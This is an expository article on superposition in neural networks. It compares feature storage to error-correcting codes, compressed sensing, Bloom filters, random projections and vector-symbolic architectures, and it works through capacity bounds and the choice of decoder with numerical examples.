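# Using coding theory and hyperdimensional computing to read neural network internals

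## Superposition and the four theories borrowed to explain it

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Superposition prevents them from reading the network one neuron at a time, because many features share the same neurons.

Engineers have dealt with this kind of storage for decades when they send messages over noisy lines, test whether an item belongs to a large set without storing the whole set, shrink data to fewer dimensions, and pack symbolic records into long vectors. Each task has its own mathematical theory of how much fits and how to recover it, and interpretability researchers have borrowed all four.

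### Features as directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, where d is the width of the layer. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations by lengths, angles and directions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. It has a value on each input, which is zero when the property is absent. Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has a fixed direction, a vector that it adds to the activations, scaled by its value. A French text that mentions a dog then produces the French vector plus the dog vector plus the vectors for its other features. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

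The hypothesis is not obviously true, because networks contain many nonlinear steps. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran a similar check on images. In a vision model, the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to roughly the activations for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten further examples, while the same test on raw pixels found no effect. Ten examples are weak evidence for a general claim, and additivity alone does not show that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

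Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and a d-dimensional space holds at most d directions that are all orthogonal to one another. A layer with m features, where m is larger than d, must therefore give some of them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference when a feature is read with a linear readout, which is one fixed inner product. If all directions have length 1, the inner product of the activations with wᵢ, the direction of feature i, equals the feature's value fᵢ plus an interference term fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for every other active feature j.

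*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2, and feature values are zero or positive. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two wrong readouts, so three features fit in two dimensions without error when only one is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, each reads as 1/2 and feature 3 reads as −1, so the ReLU leaves the right features at half their strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

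So the damage depends on how many features are active together. Features are sparse when only a few, k out of m, are active on any one input. The coherence of a set of directions is the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions in it. If no feature value exceeds 1, interference on a single reading cannot exceed k times the coherence. Shi and colleagues also show how quickly the error falls as features become rarer. They place two features in opposite directions along one dimension, each active independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder makes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the squared error is about one percent of each feature's variance.

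In *Distributed Representations* (2023), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explains the role of sparsity by counting states. His example has four shapes, each in four colours, making sixteen coloured shapes. Four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen states, enough to represent any one coloured shape if only one appears at a time. But the sixteen coloured shapes also form 120 different pairs, and the neurons have no states left to represent them. Features that combine freely use all of a layer's states, whereas features that seldom occur together leave most combinations unused, so the layer can use those states to represent other features.

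Whether real features are this rare is an empirical question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give one reason to think that many are. Language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens (word fragments). They also showed superposition forming during training. Their network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU at the end. With dense features, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which restates this toy model, treats the ReLU as essential because it suppresses small interference.

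Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons first led interpretability researchers to suspect superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, a 45-degree rotation makes each neuron respond to both features while the feature directions remain orthogonal. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 neurons in its first layer and only 8 logical clauses to detect. Training produced codes that shared neurons even though there was room for one neuron per clause. The paper attributes this to the number of possible arrangements: those that share neurons vastly outnumber those that don't, so training is more likely to find a shared one. A claim of superposition therefore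 needs overlapping directions, more features than dimensions, and a decoder that recovers the feature values to a stated accuracy. The decoder is needed because having more directions than dimensions does not guarantee that the values can be recovered.

### The common setting

One description covers all four borrowed theories, with small adjustments. There is a message f, a list of m values of which at most k are nonzero. There is a codebook W, also called a dictionary, which lists the m feature directions, each a vector of d numbers. Together they produce the activation

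h = Wf + noise,

which is shorthand for adding up the feature directions, each scaled by its value. The noise term covers random disturbance and also any structure that the listed features fail to explain. A decoder is any procedure that goes from h back to f, and a linear readout is the simplest kind.

Sparsity has two common measures. Compressed sensing counts the nonzero entries of f, while Elhage and colleagues set the probability that each entry is zero. For a long list of independent features, the two nearly agree because the number active at once is usually close to its average.

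### The four theories

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after the channel damages it. In the simplest code, the sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The permitted strings are called codewords, and the code's minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. A code with minimum distance 2t + 1 corrects every pattern of up to t errors, because the damaged string is still closer to the original codeword than to any other. Since 000 and 111 differ in three positions, the simplest code corrects any single error. The guarantee holds in the worst case, but only up to t errors.

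In an ordinary code, the sender transmits one codeword at a time, but an activation is a sum of several feature directions at different strengths. Compressed sensing, a real-valued relative of coding theory, handles such sums by recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from far fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries. If the measurement matrix is suitable and there is no noise, it recovers every sufficiently sparse vector exactly. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) connects the two fields by correcting errors in a real-valued message through an optimisation problem and relating this task to finding sparse solutions of systems with fewer equations than unknowns.

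*LP Decoding meets LP Decoding* (2009) spells out the translation, in which the sparse vector f is the error pattern rather than the codeword. The codewords are all the vectors x for which Wx = 0. Multiplying the damaged codeword x + f by W removes x and leaves Wf, which is the activation h. Suppose two different sparse vectors, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Their difference is a codeword with at most 2k nonzero entries. If the code's minimum distance is greater than 2k, every nonzero codeword has more than 2k nonzero entries, so no such pair exists and h determines f. *On the Doubly Sparse Compressed Sensing Problem* (2015) applies this rule to real-valued codes, where a minimum distance of 4t + 1 is enough to correct 2t errors. For the three directions in a plane, (1, 1, 1) is a codeword because the three vectors cancel. The minimum distance is 3, so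 the theory guarantees recovery of one active feature and no more, if values may have either sign.

A Bloom filter tests whether an item belongs to a set, using much less memory than a full list would take. It starts as a row of d zeros. A few hash functions assign each item a small group of effectively random positions, and storing the item means setting those positions to 1. Testing an item means checking its positions. If any of them holds a 0, the item is certainly not in the set, because storing it would have set them all to 1. If they all hold 1, the item is probably in the set, though other items may together have set those positions. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives but never false negatives, and using more memory lowers the rate of false positives. An item's group of positions corresponds to a feature direction made of zeros and ones. Storage differs from the common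 setting only in that two items that share a position leave a 1 there, where a sum would leave a 2.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a linear map can reduce the dimension of data while nearly preserving distances. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into a number of dimensions proportional to log n / ε² keeps every distance between two of the points within a factor of 1 ± ε. A suitably scaled random matrix is such a map with high probability. Applying such a map to m orthogonal unit vectors gives m nearly orthogonal directions in far fewer than m dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues cite the lemma as a sign that superposition is plausible. However, the lemma limits only the overlap between each pair of directions, so many small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. It also gives no method for recovering f.

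Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), also called hyperdimensional computing, began in cognitive psychology and neuroscience as a way to do symbolic reasoning with networks of simple units. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reviews these architectures. Each symbol gets a hypervector, a long and usually random vector that typically has more than a thousand entries. In the variant the paper describes, the entries are +1 or −1. The cosine between two random hypervectors with 10,000 such entries usually has a magnitude of around 0.01, so random choice alone makes them nearly orthogonal.

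Two operations build structures out of hypervectors. Bundling adds them to form a set, and the sum stays similar to every member. Binding multiplies two of them entry by entry to form a pair, and the product resembles neither. Kleyko and colleagues use both to store a record about a country in one vector:

country × USA + capital × Washington + currency × USD.

To look up the capital, we multiply the whole record by the hypervector for "capital", a step called unbinding. Each entry of that hypervector times itself is 1, so the pair that contains it becomes the hypervector for Washington, and the other pairs become noise. Because of this noise, the result only approximates the hypervector for Washington, so a clean-up step compares it with every stored hypervector and returns the nearest. Retrieval succeeds with high probability, and more reliably with longer vectors, but it lacks the kind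 of worst-case guarantee that error-correcting codes provide.

These theories also draw on one another. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property for several results, and two of the architectures it analyses are built on Bloom filters. The theories' terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Interpretability | Error-correcting codes | Compressed sensing | Bloom filters | Random projections | Vector-symbolic architectures |
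|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Possible message | Entry of the sparse vector | Possible member of the set | Original coordinate | Symbol |
| Feature direction | Codeword | Column of the measurement matrix | An item's hashed positions | Image of one coordinate axis | Hypervector |
| Codebook W | List of codewords | Measurement matrix | Hash functions | Projection matrix | Item memory |
| Activation h | Received string | Measurements | Array of bits | Projected point | Bundle |
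| Active features, k | One codeword at a time | Nonzero entries | Stored items | Nonzero coordinates | Bundled items |
| Interference | Channel errors (loose match) | Overlap between columns | Shared positions | Distortion of angles | Crosstalk |
| Decoder | Nearest codeword | Sparse optimisation | Check that all positions hold 1 | None supplied | Unbinding and clean-up |
| Guarantee | Corrects any t errors | Recovers any k-sparse vector, for suitable W | No false negatives | Distances nearly kept | Correct with high probability |

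The table's match between channel errors and interference is loose because channel errors come from outside the message, while interference comes from the other active features. A decoder that has correctly identified some of those features can therefore subtract their contribution and decode what remains.

### How the idea entered interpretability

The idea of adding representations together long predates efforts to separate them. Klindt and colleagues trace it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 defined superposition as representing "A and B" by the sum of their vectors. That definition does not require more features than dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) find the modern notion in early studies of embeddings by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. It came up again when interpretability researchers trying to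 trace circuits through networks kept finding polysemantic neurons.

The 2022 toy models gave those researchers a clear demonstration, and people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon replicated the basic results. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged both their debt to compressed sensing and the limits of the comparison. Their network had to decode with a single linear step and a ReLU, a much weaker tool than the optimisation methods of compressed sensing. Most later work was aimed at finding feature directions in language models, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active directions. By 2024 Templeton and colleagues had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, but they wrote that the theory of features and superposition "still isn't that tested".

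*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) argued that encoding information efficiently produces polysemantic neurons by default, and that noise pushes networks towards redundant codes. It reported that a network trained to reproduce its input could learn some error correction. It also warned that, for some tasks, the optimal code almost always cannot be decoded in polynomial time, so an analyst may have no practical way to read a network that stores information efficiently. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) compared the early OpenAI language model with a VSA, and reported signs of bundling and binding with nearly orthogonal vectors.

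Since 2025, research has focused more on the codes themselves. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* describes each feature by the set of neurons that carry it and explains superposition by how these sets overlap. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) uses a VSA codebook to decode language models' representations. Shi and colleagues organise the theory of superposition by type of decoder, because results that appear to conflict often assume different decoders.

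### Who knows the codebook

In all four theories, an engineer chooses a codebook of directions that overlap little, gives the decoder a copy, and makes d large enough for the expected load. Kleyko and colleagues say that taking a compound hypervector apart requires the original set of vectors and the operations that combined them. They contrast this with modern neural networks, whose hidden activations are often hard to take apart this way.

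An analyst of a trained network has the weights and can record h on as many inputs as time allows, but does not know W, f, m or k. W is a product of training and need not be a good codebook by an engineer's standards. Compressed sensing requires a matrix whose structure allows every sparse vector to be recovered, but the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often left out many features entirely, which made the remaining ones easier to recover.

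An analyst can supply a codebook from outside the model. *Hyperdimensional Probe* does this by assigning a random hypervector to each concept and comparing representations with these vectors. The analyst knows this codebook, but it may not match the one inside the language model. The alternative is to estimate W from the activations. Researchers can check the estimate in a toy model because they put the features there. They have no list of true features for a language model, so Klindt and colleagues instead measure how interpretable the recovered features are. Reconstructing h accurately does not show that the estimate is correct either, because any two non-parallel directions in a plane can reconstruct every point in it exactly, whether or not the network uses them.

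## Estimating how many features a layer can hold

An analyst of a trained network knows the width d of each layer but not the number of features m. An upper limit on m would be useful, but it depends on what a decoder has to recover, which decoder is used and how often it may fail. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity. For example, a layer of width 4,096 has room for more than 10¹⁷ directions with a coherence of at most 0.2. But if an engineer picks a million random directions in that layer and reads each with a linear readout, the simplest guarantee against wrong readings holds only when at most four features are active at a time.

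Most of the results are scaling laws. A width "of order X" means X times some constant, which the theorems often leave unspecified. Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.

### Counting messages

An activation can identify the active features only if each possible set of them produces a different activation. Specifying one set of k features out of m takes log₂ C(m, k) bits, where C(m, k) is the number of such sets. This is a little more than k log₂(m/k). For 20 active features out of a million, it is about 338 bits, or 17 bits per active feature. Encoding the features' values takes more bits.

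The number of bits a layer can supply depends on its precision. Width alone sets no limit, because a single real number with unlimited precision could hold any message. Shi and colleagues show that if each neuron's value lies between −R and R, and a decoder can tell two values apart only when they differ by at least δ, a layer of width d supplies at most d log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. At one bit per neuron, a layer of width 4,096 could specify at most 313 active features out of a million. No decoder can exceed this limit, however much computing time it has, and a practical decoder may fall far short of it.

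### Packing directions

Counting directions gives a much larger number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) sets out the standard argument. It starts with m vectors in d dimensions whose entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, so that each vector has length 1. The inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on such averages, the absolute value of this inner product exceeds μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, some codebook of m vectors with coherence no greater than μ must exist.

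So the number of directions, m, can be almost as large as e^(dμ²/4), which is exponential in the width d. At d = 4,096 and a permitted overlap of μ = 0.1, the formula allows about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width squares that number, to about 780 million. Doubling the permitted overlap at the original width allows about 6 × 10¹⁷. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument for superposition relies on this packing.

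### The Welch bound

There is also a limit in the other direction, because m unit vectors in fewer than m dimensions cannot all have small overlaps. Arrange their inner products in an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors lie in d dimensions, and d numbers that add up to m have squares that add up to at least m²/d. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d to spread over m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries. The largest overlap is therefore at least

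√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))),

which is the Welch bound. When m is much larger than d, it is close to 1/√d. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet it exactly, with overlaps of 1/2.

The limit also applies when a feature is read along a direction other than its own. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for any set of linear readouts that each return 1 for their own feature at strength 1. Without that condition, shrinking the readout vectors would seem to beat the bound, but it would also shrink the signal.

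Random directions already have an average squared overlap close to the Welch floor. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes of various shapes and found that their mean squared interference, under the best linear readout, exceeded the minimum by at most 0.05 percent. A network whose average overlap is close to the floor may therefore not have learned an efficient arrangement. They also give the extreme case of a codebook that lists the same d orthogonal directions twice. Its average squared overlap is exactly the minimum, but every direction belongs to two features, so no decoder can tell which of them is active.

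Another statistic, which Shi and colleagues call feature capacity, divides the dimensions among the features. For unit directions, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared inner products with every direction, including its own. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a share of 1, and each feature in the toy models' pentagon has a share of 2/5. The shares never add up to more than d. Like the Welch bound, feature capacity describes geometry and doesn't show whether a decoder succeeds.

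The coherence μ matters for decoding because, when k features are active, interference on one reading is at most kμ. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and a decoder marks a feature as active when its reading exceeds 1/2. Borobia and colleagues show that the decoder is right on every input with at most k active features if kμ < 1/2. Since μ cannot be much below 1/√d, where d is the layer's width, this condition guarantees correct decoding for at most about √d/2 active features, or 32 at width 4,096. *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (2011) calls this kind of limit the "square-root bottleneck".

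Carefully designed codebooks come fairly close to it. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) describes one that exists whenever d is a power of a prime. It combines d + 1 sets of d orthogonal directions and has a coherence of 1/√d. Its vectors have complex entries, but each complex number can be replaced with two real ones. The version with 2,048 complex dimensions therefore gives more than four million real directions in 4,096 dimensions, with a coherence of at most 0.022. The rule guarantees correct decoding for this codebook up to k = 22.

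### Recovering every sparse input

The square-root limit applies to one method of proof and one simple decoder. Decoders that search for a small set of features that explains the activation can do much better. In principle, 2k dimensions are enough for k active features, however large m is, because any 2k directions in general position are linearly independent, so no two k-sparse inputs share an activation. But even the slightest noise could make this scheme fail, and finding the right features could require searching through every possible set of k features.

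A width d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover features robustly with a practical algorithm. Suppose a random codebook W roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Then any two different k-sparse inputs give clearly different activations, because their difference is such a vector. The probability that a random W noticeably distorts the length of a given vector falls exponentially in d. The number of ways to choose 2k features is exponential in k log(m/k), and for each choice it is enough to check a modest grid of test vectors. A width of some constant times k log(m/k) therefore makes it likely that W roughly preserves all the lengths.

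Garg and colleagues recount that, under a condition of this kind, an optimisation method recovers every k-sparse input exactly. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a matching lower bound for noise-tolerant recovery. The formula also matches the count of bits, so with a fixed number of bits per neuron, no decoder could improve on its growth with k and m.

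### One linear readout for every input

A neuron in the next layer takes one inner product with the activation, adds a constant and applies a simple function, so it cannot run an optimisation. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a layer stores features as directions. The second is that each feature has a fixed probe direction whose inner product with the activation recovers the feature's value. They asked how wide a layer must be for the second claim to hold, with errors below a tolerance ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1.

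The packing argument gives a sufficient width. If the coherence is below ε/k, the errors from k active features add up to less than ε. Random directions for m features achieve this at a width of order k² log m / ε². For fixed k and ε, the number of features can still be exponential in the width, but the required width grows with the square of k.

Garg and colleagues prove that a cleverer choice of directions and probes could reduce the required width by at most a small factor. The width must still be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided m is large enough compared with k³. The proof uses the m × m matrix whose (i, j) entry is the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to read its own feature correctly. Its rank is at most d, because all the responses pass through d dimensions.

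An off-diagonal entry counts as large if its size exceeds ε/k. No row can have 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and an input that activated only the features for k of those entries would push the reading of an absent feature more than ε from zero.

The rest of the proof shows that a narrow layer must have such a row. Noga Alon proved that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the small entries are at most ε/k in absolute value, the rank must be at least of order (k²/log k) log n. If d is lower than that, every group of n features contains a pair whose entry is larger than ε/k in absolute value. Garg and colleagues apply this to all groups of m/(4k + 1) features.

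The interfering pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between each pair that interferes. Every group of that size contains at least one line. Turán's theorem limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, and here it implies that the graph has at least 2km lines. Since these are spread over m rows, some row has at least 2k large entries, which is the contradiction. The argument uses only features switched fully on, so it doesn't depend on allowing negative values.

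Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are only on or off, even if each probe only has to give higher readings when its feature is on than when it is off. An activation function such as a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a probe with a bias and a ReLU can separate the two cases, the inner product alone can too, with a suitable threshold. The ReLU in the toy models of superposition makes the recovered values more accurate but does not change how the required width grows with k. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could do.

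### Typical inputs

The worst-case rule requires d to grow as k² because it must hold for every input, including one whose active features all shift a reading in the same direction. On most inputs, the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. In a random codebook, the interference on one reading is a sum of k random terms, each of size about 1/√d, so its typical size is √(k/d). For all m readings to stay on the right side of a threshold, k log m must be small compared with d. So k can be of order d/log m, well above the √d that the worst-case rule allows.

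Vompa gives explicit constants. Fix the set of active features, draw the directions at random and leave out noise. All m readings are then within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Vompa checked the underlying estimates in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. The assumption that interference is normally distributed predicted the failure rate well in settings where failures were rare.

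Recovering which features are active is easier than recovering their values. Borobia and colleagues compare the two for d² features in random directions in a layer of width d. When the number of active features, k, is at most of order d/log d, a threshold at 1/2 identifies the active set exactly, with a failure probability of at most d⁻¹⁰ in wide layers. But on the same inputs, every linear readout of the values has a typical error of at least order √(k/d).

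These probabilities are over random codebooks as well as random inputs, but a trained network has one fixed codebook. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves that thresholding works for a fixed codebook up to k of order d/log d under three conditions. The codebook must have low coherence, no input can make the activation unusually long for its sparsity, and the active features must be a uniformly random set. The last condition is the least plausible for language. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* relaxes it for certain codebooks, allowing features from one part of the codebook to occur in any combination as long as the rest occur at random.

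Vompa illustrates the difficulty with "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may therefore have similar directions. In an ordinary text, each raises the reading of the other, which does no harm because both are present. In a text about Christmas in July, the overlap raises the reading for December when it should be zero. Typical-case results are reasonably accurate for ordinary inputs only if the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and they offer no protection against someone who searches for bad combinations.

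### The capacity of a bundle

Users of vector-symbolic architectures meet the same problem when they bundle k hypervectors and then test whether a given symbol is in the bundle. If bundling is addition, the test compares an inner product with a threshold. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang prove bounds implying that a width of order k log(m/δ) is enough to classify all m symbols correctly with probability 1 − δ. This agrees with the typical-case results for features, again because the hypervectors are random and independent of which symbols are bundled.

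They find the same scaling when the bundle keeps only the sign of each entry. Each sign matches a given member's corresponding entry slightly more than half the time, with a surplus of order 1/√k. Over d entries, the surplus adds up to order d/√k matches, while the best-matching of m absent symbols gets a surplus of order √(d log m) by chance. The member can therefore be distinguished from the absent symbols once d exceeds order k log m. But the entries must be rounded to signs only after all the vectors have been added. Rounding after each addition halves the first vector's surplus every time, leaving about one in a million after 20 vectors.

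Finding exactly how many symbols two of these bundles have in common is harder and needs more width. For bundles of size k, the bound requires a width of order k² times a logarithm.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

In this example, a layer of width 4,096 represents a million features, each as a random unit direction. Every active feature has strength 1, and the decoder classifies a feature as active when its linear readout exceeds 1/2.

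The packing formula gives a coherence of about 0.116, though most random draws come out nearer 0.11. At 0.116, the worst-case rule kμ < 1/2 allows at most k = 4, since 4 × 0.116 is 0.46 and 5 × 0.116 is 0.58. The rule is only slightly cautious. For almost any feature in this codebook, the overlaps with the eight features closest to it in direction add up to about 0.57, so if those eight are active, the decoder will wrongly call that feature active too.

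A random set of eight features almost never does this. The following figures are for random sets, with interference treated as normally distributed.

| Active features, k | Typical interference, √(k/d) | False positives per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.0000004 | practically none |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.003 | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |

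With 20 active features, the decoder makes one mistake in about two million inputs, although each reading is off by about 0.07. With 50, it wrongly reports about three inactive features as active per input. False positives far outnumber misses because there are a million inactive features to misread and only 50 active ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore reduces errors in the 50-feature case to about one in 30 inputs, counting both false positives and misses. With 100 active features, no threshold cleanly separates active features from inactive ones.

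Vompa's formula is a proven bound, and it certifies k = 26 here with a failure probability of 1 percent. The packing argument needs a width of about 103,000 to guarantee, with 99 percent confidence in the random draw, that every input with 20 active features decodes correctly. The designed codebook of complex bases gives that guarantee at width 4,096. So random directions do well on typical inputs but are a poor choice for the worst case.

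All these figures assume that the active features have equal strengths. Suppose that 19 of the 20 active features have strength 1 and the last has strength 0.2. Interference still has a typical size of 0.07, so about 1,700 of the inactive features will have readings above 0.2, and no threshold can pick out the weak active feature. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) shows that, in general, the number of active features that thresholding can handle scales with the square of the ratio of the weakest strength to the strongest, so a tenfold range of strengths reduces that number by a factor of 100.

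### Applying the limits to a trained network

These results describe how many features a well-designed codebook could hold, not how many a given model has. A network of width 4,096 might store a few hundred features along separate axes and leave the rest of its capacity unused. The width also doesn't rule out any realistic value of m, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows so fast with width. The features active on an input use up the capacity, and their number depends on what counts as a feature, because a finer list of properties will usually have more of them active on each input.

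The limits are still useful for testing a specific claim. Suppose someone proposes that a layer of width 4,096 holds a million equally strong features in unrelated directions, with 100 active on a typical input, and that later layers detect each feature with one linear readout and a threshold at 1/2. According to the table, this would produce 690 false positives per input. Either at least one part of the proposal is probably wrong, or the network tolerates many errors. The calculation doesn't show which. The layer might hold fewer features, arrange them so that features that occur together interfere less, or rely on several later layers to decode them.

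A decoder could also read more features than the network does. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ linear probes, so it can pick out at most d₂ features individually, even if a suitable probe exists for each of a million features.

Measuring the overlaps in an estimated codebook isn't enough to determine how many features a layer can hold either. Garg and colleagues construct a case where all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet linear readout works on every k-sparse input. They start from nearly orthogonal directions and add one large shared vector to all of them, which pushes the coherence close to 1. The probes are the original directions plus a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, so they barely respond to the vector the features share. Linear readout needs each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other features'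 directions, but those directions need not be nearly orthogonal to one another. The two conditions are nearly equivalent if all the directions and probes have length close to 1, but a trained network need not keep them that short. An analyst who reads each feature along its own direction could therefore find heavy interference that better probes would remove.

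## Choosing a decoder when the feature directions are known

An analyst who knows every feature direction still has to choose a decoder to recover the feature values f from an activation h. Decoders differ in how much computation they need per activation, and they can identify different features as active.

A codebook with four features in three dimensions is small enough to show this by hand. The first three directions are the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The fourth is (1, 1, 1)/√3, a unit vector whose inner product with each axis is 0.577. Features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, so the activation is (1, 1, 0). Five decoders give these values:

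| Decoder | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched filter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.155 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.577 |
| Calibrated pseudoinverse | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.155 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.732 |
| Basis pursuit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Linear readouts

A matched filter takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, so its estimate of f is Wᵀh. It gives the inactive fourth feature the highest reading, because each of the two active features adds 0.577 to that reading. The matched filter requires the least computation of the decoders, with one multiplication per entry of W, or about 4 billion per activation in the earlier example of a million features in a layer of width 4,096.

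The pseudoinverse accounts for the overlaps by computing Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹h, the list of values with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces h exactly. The analyst computes Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ once, after which decoding each activation takes about as much computation as with the matched filter. In the example, the pseudoinverse ranks the two active features first, but by a small margin. Minimising the sum of squares tends to give many small values rather than a few large ones, so the pseudoinverse spreads the activation over all four features.

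Its readings are also on different scales. When feature 4 is active alone with value 1, its probe reads 0.5, less than the 0.577 it reads here while the feature is inactive. Calibration rescales each probe so that it reads 1 when its own feature is active alone with value 1. After calibration, feature 4 again has the highest reading.

Shi and colleagues calculate how much the best linear readout improves on the matched filter when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the codebook has the smallest possible total squared overlap. The mean squared error falls by a factor of m/d, which is 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. But for such a codebook, the best linear readout is the matched filter multiplied by d/m, so it ranks the features in the same order and reduces the error by shrinking the estimates close to zero. It explains d/m of the features' variance,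 or about 0.4 percent.

Correcting for overlap can help more with other codebooks. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoders on sequences of symbols, with each sequence stored in one vector of length 500. When the alphabet was small, a linear readout adjusted for the expected covariance of the hypervectors recovered substantially more information than the matched filter.

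### Adding a ReLU or a threshold

In the earlier example, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so the share d/m is one half. Each feature is active independently with probability p. If their values are 0 or 1, h = f₁ − f₂, and the best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. The variance of h is twice that of f₁, and the covariance of h and f₁ equals the variance of f₁, so their squared correlation is 1/2. The best linear readout therefore explains half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are.

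A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Its mean squared error is p², the probability that both are active. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

where R² is the share of variance explained. This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Above p = 1/3, the ReLU decoder does worse than the linear one.

A feature can be present and easy to read even when a linear probe for it has a low R². In the million-feature layer with 20 features active, the best linear readout explains only 0.4 percent of a feature's variance, but a threshold on the matched filter's readings makes only about one mistake in two million inputs. R² is low because a feature that is active on one input in 50,000 has a variance of only 0.00002, while interference adds a squared error of about 0.005 to each reading. The threshold removes nearly all of that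 error. A researcher who relied on R² might conclude that the layer did not represent the feature, even though a probe trained as a classifier would find it easily.

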